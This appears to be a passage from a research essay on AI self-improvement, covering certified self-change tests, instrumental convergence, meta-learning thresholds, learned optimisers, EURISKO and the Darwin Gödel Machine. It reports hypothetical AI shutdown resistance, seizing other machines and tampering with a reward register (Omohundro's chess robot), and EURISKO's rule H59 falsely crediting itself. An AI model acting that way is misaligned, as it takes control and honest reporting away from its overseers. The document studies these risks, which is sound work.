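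$$U(s) = E_{Z \sim P}\left[r(s, Z)\right]$$

The system can use any method to propose a change. It then freezes the new version, compares it with the current one on fresh examples, and adopts it only if it passes the test at level $\alpha_k$, where $k$ counts the tests so far. The levels must add up to at most a total error budget $\delta$. One suitable choice is $\alpha_k = \delta/[k(k+1)]$, which for a budget of 5% allows 2.5% for the first test, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth.

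Each test wrongly accepts a useless or harmful change with probability at most $\alpha_k$. These bounds sum to at most $\delta$, so the probability that the system *ever* accepts such a change is at most $\delta$, however many changes it tries. There is therefore at least a 95% chance that utility never falls. Like the Gödel machine, the system might never find an improvement.

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a small numerical problem with 2,000 runs of 40 rounds each. When the system accepted changes after a quick screening, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one change that was not an improvement. With the gate, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the gate required about nine times as many evaluations. A looser test that ignored the total budget did just as well with slightly fewer evaluations. In a separate trial on an image classifier, the gate accepted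 one change that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points and rejected another whose apparent gain disappeared on new images. This trial shows that the procedure runs, but two decisions are too few to measure its error rate.

Certifying a small gain takes many comparisons. According to a formula from Wu and colleagues, about 2,400 paired comparisons are enough for a 90% chance of accepting a true gain of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 at the first test. At the tenth test, the number is about 3,700. A gain of 0.01 takes a hundred times as many. More efficient tests exist, but Wu and colleagues prove that if the evidence each test can supply is limited, in a sense they define precisely, the expected number of accepted changes is finite. Under those conditions the system eventually stops improving, even if good changes remain.

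Wu and colleagues distinguish a trained model from the procedure that trained it, and a certificate for the model does not cover the procedure. This is close to the distinction between task performance and learning ability. To certify better general learning, each comparison would have to use a newly drawn task, which the old and new versions would both learn from the start. Thousands of comparisons would then require thousands of learning runs for each version. Wu and colleagues have certified a trained model, but they do not count their earlier experiments with training procedures as certified improvements.

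The gate requires that self-changes cannot alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the error budget, whereas Schmidhuber's design leaves everything open to rewriting. If the distribution of tasks changes, the old certificates no longer apply, even if the error budget is divided among successive periods. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) likewise finds that verification and evaluation limit how far reliable self-change can raise performance.

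A self-improving system often causes such changes itself, by generating its own practice data and tests. Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, stresses that the classical guarantees are then no longer certified, though they may still hold. Learning can still settle if each update shifts the data only slightly. Sengupta's system, which puts gates around a frozen language model, solved four or five more of 52 software tasks than a control version did. But these runs left out the gate for changes to the harness because it was too slow, so they are not evidence that this gate works.

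Systems can improve on unfamiliar tasks without such a certificate. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent propose 99 rewrites of a research agent's code and kept the seven that raised its score on private data. Some of the largest gains came in weather forecasting, a kind of task not used to select the rewrites. Neither Baxter's bound nor the gate of Wu and colleagues would have predicted those gains, because both apply only to tasks from the source the system has already sampled.

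## Would a self-improving AI have reason to prefer general learning to narrow skill?

A system that cannot prove a change will help may still have good reason to expect that it will. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that almost any advanced AI with a goal will try to improve itself, whatever the goal. Such a system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal, and changing its own software or hardware is one of them, because a good change makes every later action more effective. Omohundro calls this tendency a "drive", meaning only that it will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

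Better cognition need not mean better general learning. Omohundro says in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) that a system gains forever if it can improve "the rate at which it can learn within its domain". A robot whose goal is to win chess games has reason to learn chess faster, but has reason to learn other things only if they help it win more games. Omohundro thinks many other things would help. The robot can't win games if it is switched off, and more resources would help it win more, so he expects it to resist shutdown and break into other machines. To prepare for this, it would need to learn about people and computer security as well as chess.

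In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate aims help with so many different final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this the "instrumental convergence thesis" and later developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). He included cognitive enhancement among these aims, since better reasoning leads to better decisions, which help with most goals. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* likewise argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, because being smarter helps with whatever they want.

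Bostrom notes exceptions in which an agent gains little from more knowledge or better reasoning. An agent with reliable expert advice may have little use for knowledge of its own. If it values information only as a means, information that will never affect its decisions is worth nothing to it. An agent with inconsistent probability estimates can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but the inconsistency does little harm if it never bets. Similarly, a sea squirt larva has less need for its brain once it has attached itself permanently to a rock, and it then digests part of it.

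The argument favours general learning over a narrow skill only if the system's goal extends over a long future, the system cannot foresee most of the tasks in that future, and it has the resources to make the change.

### When the general upgrade pays

Suppose a system can make one of two changes. A general upgrade to its learning adds $g$ points on each of $N$ future tasks and costs $C_G$ points. A special fix adds $s$ points on each of $m$ tasks that the system knows are coming, and costs $C_S$. The upgrade is the better choice when

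$$gN - C_G > sm - C_S$$

Suppose the upgrade adds 1 point per task and uses 200 units of resources, while the fix adds 20 points on each of 10 tasks and uses 20 units.

| Future tasks | Net gain from the upgrade | Net gain from the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −100 | 180 |
| 300 | 100 | 180 |
| 380 | 180 | 180 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 180 |

With 300 tasks ahead, the upgrade is worth making but the fix is still better. The upgrade wins only with more than 380.

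If the known tasks keep recurring, the upgrade may never become the better choice, however many tasks lie ahead. Suppose known tasks make up a fraction $k$ of all future tasks, so that the fix adds $20kN$ points in total. If $k$ is 1%, the upgrade is better after 225 tasks. If $k$ is 5% or more, the upgrade is never better, because the fix adds at least as many points per task on average and takes less to implement.

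A system may also give less weight to later tasks. If it values each task at 99% of the one before, an endless series is worth only as much as 100 tasks at full value, half the number needed to justify the upgrade. Bostrom lists a high discount rate among the reasons even a superintelligence without rivals might not develop a technology.

A system with enough resources could make both changes. In a lecture at Stanford, Omohundro (2007) gave a general rule for dividing resources, the "Resource Balance Principle". Under this principle, a system should move resources to wherever they add most until a little more would add the same amount everywhere. He applies it to memory, computing time and the time spent on each learning task. With 1,000 tasks ahead, the fix returns ten points for each point spent and the upgrade returns five, so the fix should come first. He also describes programs that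 store the answers to frequent inputs, with a complete lookup table as the extreme case. His theory therefore supports using narrow solutions for predictable problems.

General learning has another advantage in a system that keeps changing itself, because it can make later fixes easier. If each new fix needs 15 points after the upgrade instead of 20, forty fixes save 200 points. That makes up for the points used on the upgrade, even if it never raises a score directly. This is probably the best argument for general learning here, though it still depends on the system having many unsolved problems ahead.

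Bostrom's clearest case is an agent with fairly unbounded goals that is in a position to become the first superintelligence and shape the whole future. Few systems are in that position, but for one that is, $N$ is enormous and $g$ may be too, so cognitive enhancement is worth almost any sacrifice.

Even when an AI has an incentive to prefer general learning to narrow skill, it will not necessarily act on it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports an argument by the philosopher Gallow that randomly chosen desires would bias an agent towards certain choices without guaranteeing any of them, and concedes that behaviour cannot be predicted from an incentive of unknown size. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares power with money, which most people pursue to some extent, though few would rob a bank for it.

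In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power serves many goals. But he doubts that the claim predicts much, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. I think learning ability raises the same difficulty. If one upgrade helps a system learn languages and another helps it learn games, which upgrade is better depends on which tasks matter to the system.

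### A changed system might not share the old goals

Omohundro and Bostrom both recognise a reason for caution. If a change subtly alters a system's goals, the system will spend its whole future pursuing the wrong thing, as judged by the goals it has now. Omohundro expects systems to study themselves closely before making changes. Peter Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to. (Salib, a law professor, writes of AIs "fearing" improvement, but notes that readers can take such words as metaphors for how the systems would act.)

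Salib's main example is an AI rewarded for making paper clips. During training it bent metal into clips, and it may have come to value bending metal rather than making clips. If it trains a more capable version on the same reward, that version may discover that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. The new version makes more paper clips, but it fails by the old system's values. The old system can't copy its real goals into the new one, because they are spread over billions of parameters that nobody knows how to interpret.

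Researchers have seen trained systems acquire the wrong goal in this way. Salib describes a program that learned to open chests with keys in an environment where keys were scarce. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although the extra keys were useless.

Even a small risk of this kind can outweigh the upgrade in the earlier example. Suppose the system averages 50 points a task and expects 1,000 tasks, so the upgrade is worth a net 800 points. If the upgraded system has probability $p$ of scoring nothing by the old goals, the expected gain is $800 - 51{,}000p$, which is negative once $p$ exceeds about 1.6%. With more tasks ahead, the acceptable risk rises only slightly and always stays below 2%, because the system also has more to lose. An upgrade that doubled the score to 100 would justify a risk of nearly 50%, so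 Salib's argument is strongest against modest upgrades.

Some changes seem safer than retraining. A system could make exact copies of itself, but Salib replies that each copy is a rival if the system's goal is to maximise the metal that *it* bends. It could also run on faster hardware. Salib concedes that this is relatively low-risk, though building the hardware might attract human attention, and a much faster system might develop new priorities. Copies and faster chips don't help a system learn more from each example, but changes to the harness sometimes do, as with OpenAI's two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. A cautious system might therefore prefer to change its memory and tools, though many of these changes would be fixes for specific problems and only some would be general.

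Another reply is that a system that modifies itself instead of building a successor has no rival to worry about. Salib, posting on the Alignment Forum as petersalib, answered that the danger is the same in both cases, because the new version would want to keep its changed goals. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) gives some formal support to this worry. In its model, self-modification can make agents that optimise imperfectly drift from their original goals exponentially fast, but it does not do this to agents that only lack knowledge.

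*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* is more hopeful. It argues that each generation has to align only a slightly more capable successor, and that AIs may find it easier than people do to interpret another AI's mind. Small steps should make each change safer, but they also mean more changes. If each step carries a 1% risk of losing the original goals and mistakes can't be corrected, the chance that those goals survive 50 steps is about 60%. The argument works if the risk per step is very small or if systems can catch errors before passing them on.

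Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which AIs become able to recognise the risk, improve themselves, and align an improved version. He expects them to gain these abilities in that order, from easiest to hardest. If the decision were up to the AIs, progress would then level off at roughly human ability until they solved alignment. If they learned to align successors before they could improve themselves, progress would not pause. Salib's evidence in 2024 was that GPT-4 could explain the risk but did not seem very good at machine-learning research. Agents have since begun to do such research, including the rewrites that Srikanth and colleagues tested. A system that can explain the risk also might not act on it.

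### Changing the reward, or stopping early

A system that values its reward signal may gain most from a change to itself that is unrelated to learning. Omohundro imagines a chess robot with an internal register that counts its wins. If the robot's goal is to make the number in the register as large as possible, it can increase the number without playing, which is a narrow change with a very large gain on one known task.

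Omohundro's answer is to define the goal by what happens in the world. A chess robot that values actual wins gains nothing from a false count and has reason to protect the register from tampering. But developers who train a system by reinforcement learning don't specify its goal directly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that this kind of training rewards a system's behavior, but the reasons for that behavior remain largely unknown. The robot might end up valuing wins, the register, or something else that correlated with both during training.

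A robot that valued the register would still have some reason to learn, since it might need to work out how to reach the register and stop people from resetting it. Those tasks could require broad skills, but the robot would have no reason to get better at chess.

A system with a modest goal might stop improving even sooner. An AI that has to make 32 paper clips seems to need no further abilities once it has made them. Bostrom replies that it could never be certain it had succeeded, so it might keep acquiring resources to recheck the clips. This holds only if checking uses up nothing the system cares about. Suppose it has a 1% doubt, each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, and each check uses resources worth 0.01% of the value of success. The first two checks are worth making, but the third would gain only 0.009%. Even if the system did keep counting paper clips, it would have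 reason to improve its counting, which is a narrow skill.

### Choosing changes and being selected

These arguments all concern a system that judges possible changes by its own goals. In most current self-improving systems, developers have the final say because they choose the score used to select changes. Salib explicitly excludes narrow systems that people might use to improve AI, so his argument gives no reason to expect a pause while people make the decisions.

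Omohundro draws a similar contrast between self-improving AI and evolution. Evolution fixes only the weaknesses something is currently exploiting, which is why, in his view, people reason well in situations that were common in their evolutionary past and often badly in new ones. A system that chose its own changes could also prepare for problems it had never met. Selecting changes by test score shares this limitation with evolution, because a weakness the tests don't expose has no effect on which changes survive.

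Suppose the selection score is the average on the ten known tasks from the earlier example. The special fix raises it by 20 points and the general upgrade by 1. If there is room for only one change, the process keeps the fix whether the system will later face 100 tasks or 100,000, because the score doesn't depend on the number of future tasks. The process might not even detect the upgrade. The bound that required about 600 tasks to measure a gain to within 10 points requires about 60,000 to measure one to within 1 point. A system that understood why the upgrade worked could choose it without running so many tests, but if the score still decided which changes were kept, the system would have reason to propose the fix instead.

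Selection can also favour general learning in a system that cares only about the task in front of it. If the developers replaced the ten tasks with unfamiliar ones in every round, the special fix would not help, and the process would tend to keep the upgrade whenever the tests were large enough to detect its benefit.

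## When does training on many tasks produce a general way of learning?

Training on many tasks tends to produce a general way of learning when the tasks are too numerous and varied for the system to do well by memorising them. The evidence comes mainly from meta-learning. Trained systems often generalise further than any theorem guarantees, but some have failed as soon as the tasks differed from those in training.

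### Two nested loops

Meta-learning puts one learning process inside another. In the inner loop, a system learns a single task from examples. The outer loop repeats this for many tasks and adjusts the system, such as its starting parameters or learning rule, so that the inner loop gives better results on average.

Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced in 2017, adjusts the starting parameters $\theta$. In its simplest form the objective is

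$$\min_\theta \; E_{\mathcal{T} \sim p(\mathcal{T})}\left[ L^{\text{test}}_{\mathcal{T}}\left(\theta - \alpha \nabla L^{\text{train}}_{\mathcal{T}}(\theta)\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is a task drawn at random from the distribution $p(\mathcal{T})$, $L^{\text{train}}$ is the error on the examples the system learns from, and $L^{\text{test}}$ is the error on fresh examples of the same task. The expression inside the large round brackets gives the parameters after one step of gradient descent, which moves them by $\alpha$ times the slope in the direction that reduces the error fastest. The outer loop therefore minimises the error *after* learning.

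An example with one parameter and two equally likely tasks shows the difference. Task A has error $5\theta^2$, task B has error $0.5(\theta - 1)^2$, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. Ordinary training minimises the average error before learning, which puts $\theta$ at about 0.09, with an average error of 0.23. One learning step from there solves A but hardly helps with B, so the average only falls to 0.17. MAML instead sets $\theta$ to 1, where the average error before learning is 2.5, about eleven times as high. But B's error is already zero there and one step solves A, so the average error after learning is zero. Selecting systems by their error before learning would therefore reject the better learner.

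The objective covers only tasks from $p(\mathcal{T})$, the same limit that applies to Baxter's bounds.

The idea is much older than MAML. Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis used genetic programming, which breeds programs by mutation and selection, to improve genetic programming itself. In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell used gradient descent to train a recurrent network, a neural network with an internal memory, and then froze its weights. The frozen network could still learn a new function from examples, because the learning took place in its memory.

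### Learning from the prompt

Similarly, a large language model given a few solved examples of an unfamiliar task in its prompt can often solve the next one, although its weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning. Training is the outer loop, and processing the prompt is the inner loop.

Developers originally trained language models only to predict the next piece of text. The ability to learn a task from the prompt, called in-context learning, appeared as a by-product, probably because patterns early in a passage often help to predict what comes later. General learning ability can therefore improve even when the training score doesn't measure it directly. But it is hard to tell whether a model has learned a new task from the prompt or recognised one from its training data, since nobody can list every task in that data.

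Researchers therefore turned to problems where they control the tasks completely. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on random linear functions of 20 numbers. When the transformer was given examples of a function not seen in training, its average error on a normalised scale was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard statistical method, reaches zero error after 20. Every training sequence used a new function, so memorising functions would not have helped.

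### The task-diversity threshold

Real training data contains a limited set of tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied how large that set has to be to produce a general way of learning. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. Each example contains eight random numbers and a target, which is their weighted sum plus some noise. The transformer receives up to 16 examples and predicts each target from its eight numbers and the examples before it. The researchers trained transformers on $M$ different tasks, with $M$ up to about a million, and tested them on both the training tasks and new ones.

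They could calculate the best possible strategy for each test. For the $M$ training tasks, it is a weighted average of the known answers:

$$\hat{w} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\, w^{(i)}, \qquad p_i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j \left(y_j - w^{(i)} \cdot x_j\right)^2\right)$$

where $w^{(i)}$ is the $i$th training task, $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the inputs and target of example $j$, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. Tasks that fit the examples well get most of the weight. For new tasks, the best strategy is ridge regression, a version of least squares that allows for noise:

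$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

This formula contains no training tasks. ($X$ and $y$ collect the inputs and targets seen so far, and $I$ is the identity matrix.)

Suppose each task has one weight to find, the two training tasks had weights of 1 and 3, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.25. If the current task is the one with weight 3, then after a single example with input 1 and target 3, the memorising strategy estimates the weight as 3.00 and ridge regression estimates it as 2.40. If the task is a new one with weight 5, the memorising strategy can never estimate a weight above 3, while ridge regression reaches 4.92 after 16 examples with input 1 and target 5.

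With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorising strategy and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. The change was clearest when Raventós and colleagues trained on more examples of the same tasks. The extra examples moved the transformer away from ridge regression when the number of tasks was below a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768, and closer to it when the number was above that threshold.

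For every finite number of training tasks, memorising those tasks gives the best training score. A transformer that fully minimised its training error would therefore never match ridge regression on new tasks. The transformers above the threshold became general learners because training did not find the solution with the best score. This is a concern for self-improving systems because a more effective search for high scores might find the narrow solution.

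As tasks became more complex, the threshold grew slowly compared with the space of possible tasks, which grows exponentially. It roughly doubled each time the number of weights in a task doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32. A penalty on large network weights lowered the threshold but also reduced accuracy somewhat. Larger networks had a higher threshold, up to a point, presumably because they could store more tasks.

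### Generality can be temporary

A general learner can become a narrow one if training continues. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on random sequences of ten symbols. In each sequence, the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one, and a task is one complete table of these probabilities. A transformer can predict the next symbol by counting which symbols have followed the current one, which works even for an unfamiliar table, or by identifying which training table produced the sequence and recalling the rest of that table.

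Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of tables. With fewer than about 94, the transformer memorised them. Between 94 and an estimated 7,000, it first learned the counting method and later replaced it with memorised tables, because these gave lower training error. Above 7,000, it appeared to keep the counting method indefinitely.

The lower threshold depends on how fast one part of the network learns to count relative to how fast another part memorises. When Gibson and colleagues slowed down the part that learns to count, without changing what the network could represent, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network a label for the table in use, the threshold rose tenfold. The upper threshold appears to depend on how many tables the network can store and retrieve. In a simplified model, removing one layer from the part that retrieves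 tables cut this threshold by a factor of ten.

*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) shows the same contrast in a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. With 10 training tasks, the error on new tasks rises as training goes on, while with 100 it falls steadily. The error on the training tasks falls in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model is getting better or worse at new tasks.

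### Different kinds of variety

Training on many tasks may not produce a general way of learning if the tasks are too similar. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) also used linear functions, but represented each task as a point on a sphere and trained only on a cap around one pole. They measured the cap by the angle from the pole to its edge, so a 180° cap covers the whole sphere. Transformers trained on caps smaller than about 120° did well on new tasks inside the cap and worse outside it. Those trained on larger caps did about equally well everywhere, including near the opposite pole. With noisier data, the change came at about 135°.

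The transformers extended their learning to a region of the sphere they had not trained on, but only when their training covered most of the sphere. In the ten dimensions that Goddard and colleagues mainly used, a 120° cap contains about 94% of the sphere's surface. The change came at the same angle in three dimensions, where the cap contains 75%.

On tasks from a small cap, the specialised transformers needed fewer examples than least squares. A test on new tasks from that cap would therefore have ranked these narrow learners above least squares, the more general method.

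Later theoretical work also mostly finds that task variety helps, with some qualifications. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that variety can speed up training, because a network first learns the structure that tasks share and then picks up the differences quickly. Variety can also allow success on tasks that had zero probability in training. According to *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026), one kind of learner becomes less accurate on its training tasks as it gains this ability, while another mostly just gets better at new ones. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) finds that including more extreme tasks helps when the test tasks are very different, but only if there are enough training tasks.

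Even after varied training, transformers can fail when new problems differ from the training problems in certain ways. Goddard and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers trained on a variety of tasks largely failed when the rule connecting inputs to answers changed in kind. *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) trained transformers on least-squares problems and then changed the distribution of the target values. Gradient descent performed much better than the transformers after the change, which suggests that the transformers had learned a method that works in the training range rather than the standard algorithm.

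### Learning rules found by search

In these experiments, the way of learning is hidden in a network's weights, but researchers have also searched for explicit learning rules that other systems can use. In *AutoML-Zero* (2020), Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved programs made only of basic mathematical operations and scored them on small image-classification tasks. The search rediscovered simple neural networks and backpropagation, the standard method of training them.

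Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, did this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They looked for an update rule, the procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes to its parameters:

$$\eta^* = \arg\max_\eta \; E_{\mathcal{E} \sim p(\mathcal{E})}\, E_{\theta_0 \sim p(\theta_0)}\left[G\right]$$

Here $\eta$ stands for the parameters of the rule, $\mathcal{E}$ is a random environment, $\theta_0$ is an untrained agent, and $G$ is the agent's expected reward after learning with that rule. The rule is a neural network that receives the rewards, the agent's predictions and the probability of the action taken, but not the agent's observations. It therefore can't store what a particular game looks like, and it can work unchanged in environments with different observations and controls.

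The search used up to 15 toy environments: small grids with objects to collect, and chains of decisions in which the first choice determines a reward at the end. Oh and colleagues used the finished rule to train new agents on Atari video games, and the agents beat human scores on 14 games. Performance on Atari improved quickly with more toy environments, and adding the chains helped a great deal. This suggests that a few well-chosen problems can help more than many similar ones. The rule was still weaker on Atari than A2C, a standard hand-designed method, though it beat A2C on most of the toy environments.

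DiscoRL, a much larger project at Google DeepMind, moved from toy problems to full games. In *disco rl*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) used 57 Atari games to discover a learning rule called Disco57, then tested it on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They next added both collections to the training set to discover Disco103, and tested the two rules on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban, which were in neither training set. The rules matched or beat leading hand-designed methods on several benchmarks. They improved as the training environments became more numerous, varied and complex, and as the total amount of experience grew.

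*GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tried to discover a learning rule using games whose dynamics and rewards came from random neural networks, because the number of games made by people is limited. After training on 16 such games, the rule outperformed its untrained version on all 26 games tested. On four new games from the same generator, it covered an average of 96% of the distance from random play to DQN, a hand-designed method. On six games designed by people, it covered only 19% to 65% of the distance from the untrained rule to DQN. Results also varied between runs. In the Atari game Space Invaders, three of the five agents scored between 271 and 284, while the other two scored 19 and 34.

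The gap may be due to too little variety in the generated games, too little training, or both. GREMLIN's discovery run took about 225 million steps, compared with about 34 billion for Disco57.

Gaspard also tested Disco103, which beat DQN on two of the six human-designed games and lost on four. One of those four was Breakout, which belongs to the standard set of 57 Atari games. Agents that used Disco103 averaged 1.55 points on it, compared with 1.42 for an untrained rule and 9.18 for DQN. The game was familiar, but these agents were small networks that read the console's memory and trained for 4 million steps, while DiscoRL's agents had learned from images for at least 20 million. A learning rule can therefore fail on a known task because the learner has changed, which matters for a system that keeps redesigning itself. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) describes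 a related difficulty in cooperative games, where an agent's teammates are also learning, so the environment changes while the agent adapts to it.

### Learned optimisers

An optimiser is the rule for how much to change each weight of a neural network during training. Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, both designed by people. A learned optimiser comes from meta-learning instead, and in principle it could improve the training of almost any network.

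The largest attempt produced VeLO, a general-purpose optimiser. According to *Celo2* (2026), training it took 4,000 months of computing on TPUs, Google's AI chips, yet it failed on models with more than 600 million parameters. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) trained its optimisers on only four tiny image tasks, and they were less robust to changes in model size than strong hand-designed ones. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) reviews similar failures among methods that learn to control or select optimisation algorithms. These methods failed on test problems from a different source, while classical algorithms remained reliable.

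Two results from 2026 show that such failures aren't inevitable. The optimiser in *Celo2* needed only 4.5 hours of training on a graphics processor. It then trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, a task about a million times larger than its own training tasks, and outperformed both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* reports an optimiser that worked on a model about 10,000 times larger than any in its meta-training. It also worked on language tasks, although it had trained only on classification.

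Extra computing power can't explain the difference between VeLO and Celo2. Celo2, the newer optimiser, has a simpler form that normalises its updates, which probably stops it from relying on features peculiar to small models. The rule found by Oh and colleagues in 2020 also worked in new environments partly because it could not depend on what the training environments looked like. People chose the restriction in both cases, so part of the generality came from the designers rather than the search.

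### Why the conditions don't add up to a guarantee

General learning depends on both task variety and limited memory, so a self-improving system can become less general by enlarging itself. In the experiments of Raventós and colleagues, the number of tasks needed for more training to produce a more general learner was between 2,048 and 4,096 for a small transformer and between 16,384 and 32,768 for a larger one. If a system of the smaller size trains on a fixed set of 10,000 tasks, more training makes it more general. If it then upgrades itself to the larger size and keeps the same tasks, more training makes it narrower. The upgrade would also raise its score on those tasks, so selection by score would keep it.

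Developers could respond by adding tasks whenever the system grows, but outside simple problems nobody knows how many are enough. The angle between two linear functions is a natural measure of how different they are, but there is no accepted equivalent for computer programs or scientific problems. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear even how to divide text into tasks. Srikanth and colleagues chose varied tasks for their self-rewriting research agent, to favour general mechanisms over tricks that suit one task, but they had no threshold to aim for.

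The remaining option is to test on new tasks. Only tasks from outside the training source would have shown that the small-cap transformers were specialists. Such tasks stop being new once developers train on them, as happened when ProcGen and DMLab-30 became part of the training set for Disco103. Even a good result on NetHack is direct evidence only about NetHack and similar games, and only for the kinds of agent that the researchers tried.

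## Does a higher task score make a system better at improving itself?

A higher task score can make a system better at improving itself when the tasks resemble that work, as when a coding agent edits its own code. Even then, an agent's score has been a weak predictor of how good the later versions it produces will be.

### EURISKO

In the mid-1970s, Douglas Lenat wrote AM, a program that discovered mathematical concepts by following heuristics, or rules of thumb. Lenat and Brown write in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that AM's ultimate limitation was its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the subjects it opened up. Lenat's next program, EURISKO, therefore treated heuristics as one more subject to explore.

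As Lenat explains in *EURISKO* (1983), each rule was a record with labelled fields for its conditions, its actions and its "Worth", a score from 0 to 1,000. Rules could edit other rules in the same way that they edited mathematical concepts. For example, one rule was to generalise anything that had often succeeded. EURISKO applied it to a rule called H12, changing an "and" in H12's conditions to an "or". The new version passed the first, quick test of relevance much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, two of which became permanent. This slightly improved EURISKO's ability to improve itself, because the new rules affected how it edited rules afterwards.

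Another new rule, H59, soon had nearly the highest possible Worth. Lenat could not tell why until he monitored it closely. Whenever EURISKO made a highly rated conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was reward hacking, since H59 had contributed nothing to the conjectures. The rules could also rewrite any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat eventually prevented them from changing a small part of the code.

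EURISKO's best-known success was in a war game about spaceship fleets, where its designs won a national tournament in 1981 and 1982. Lenat reviewed its results about every 12 hours of machine time, deleting bad rules and rewarding good ones, and gave himself 60% of the credit. Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO put 101 people on ships that needed 99, and the first hit still left enough people to run the ship. When the organisers changed the rules, many of the designs became useless, but most of EURISKO's general heuristics about the game still worked.

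Success at the game did not make EURISKO good at rewriting itself. Its attempts to change its own control code always produced bugs, which Lenat attributed partly to its limited knowledge of programming. Editing heuristics was also much harder than he had expected. AM's concepts were short pieces of Lisp code, and a small change to one often produced another meaningful concept. But many heuristics had conditions or actions more than a page long, and similar changes almost always made them useless.

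To remedy this, Lenat divided the rules into more specialised fields, until a typical field held three lines of code instead of 60. Edits then produced useful rules again, but the program needed a new kind of field for about every seven heuristics it found. In elementary mathematics, the program ran for 500 hours and found 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful ones specific to set theory or number theory.

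### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Language models can program, which removes one of EURISKO's main obstacles. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) present in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaces the original Gödel machine's proofs with tests on coding tasks. It starts with an archive of one agent, a language model with frozen weights and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. It then repeats these steps:

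1. It picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, producing a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and then more if it does well enough. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

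The chance of picking agent $i$ as a parent is proportional to

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(\alpha_i - 0.5)}} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score as a fraction and $n_i$ is the number of its children that can edit code. An agent that scores 50% and has four such children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 30% and has none gets 0.12. The weaker agent is slightly more likely to become a parent because the search has explored it less.

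Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 80 rounds each on SWE-bench, a set of real problems reported in Python projects, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the SWE-bench tasks they used, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark. The agents had learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

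### Is coding skill the same as skill at self-editing?

The DGM's central assumption is that an agent with a higher coding score is also better at editing itself, because editing itself is a coding task. To test whether self-improvement helped, Zhang and colleagues kept the improver fixed, so the starting agent made every edit.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
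| Frozen improver | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the best scorer | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

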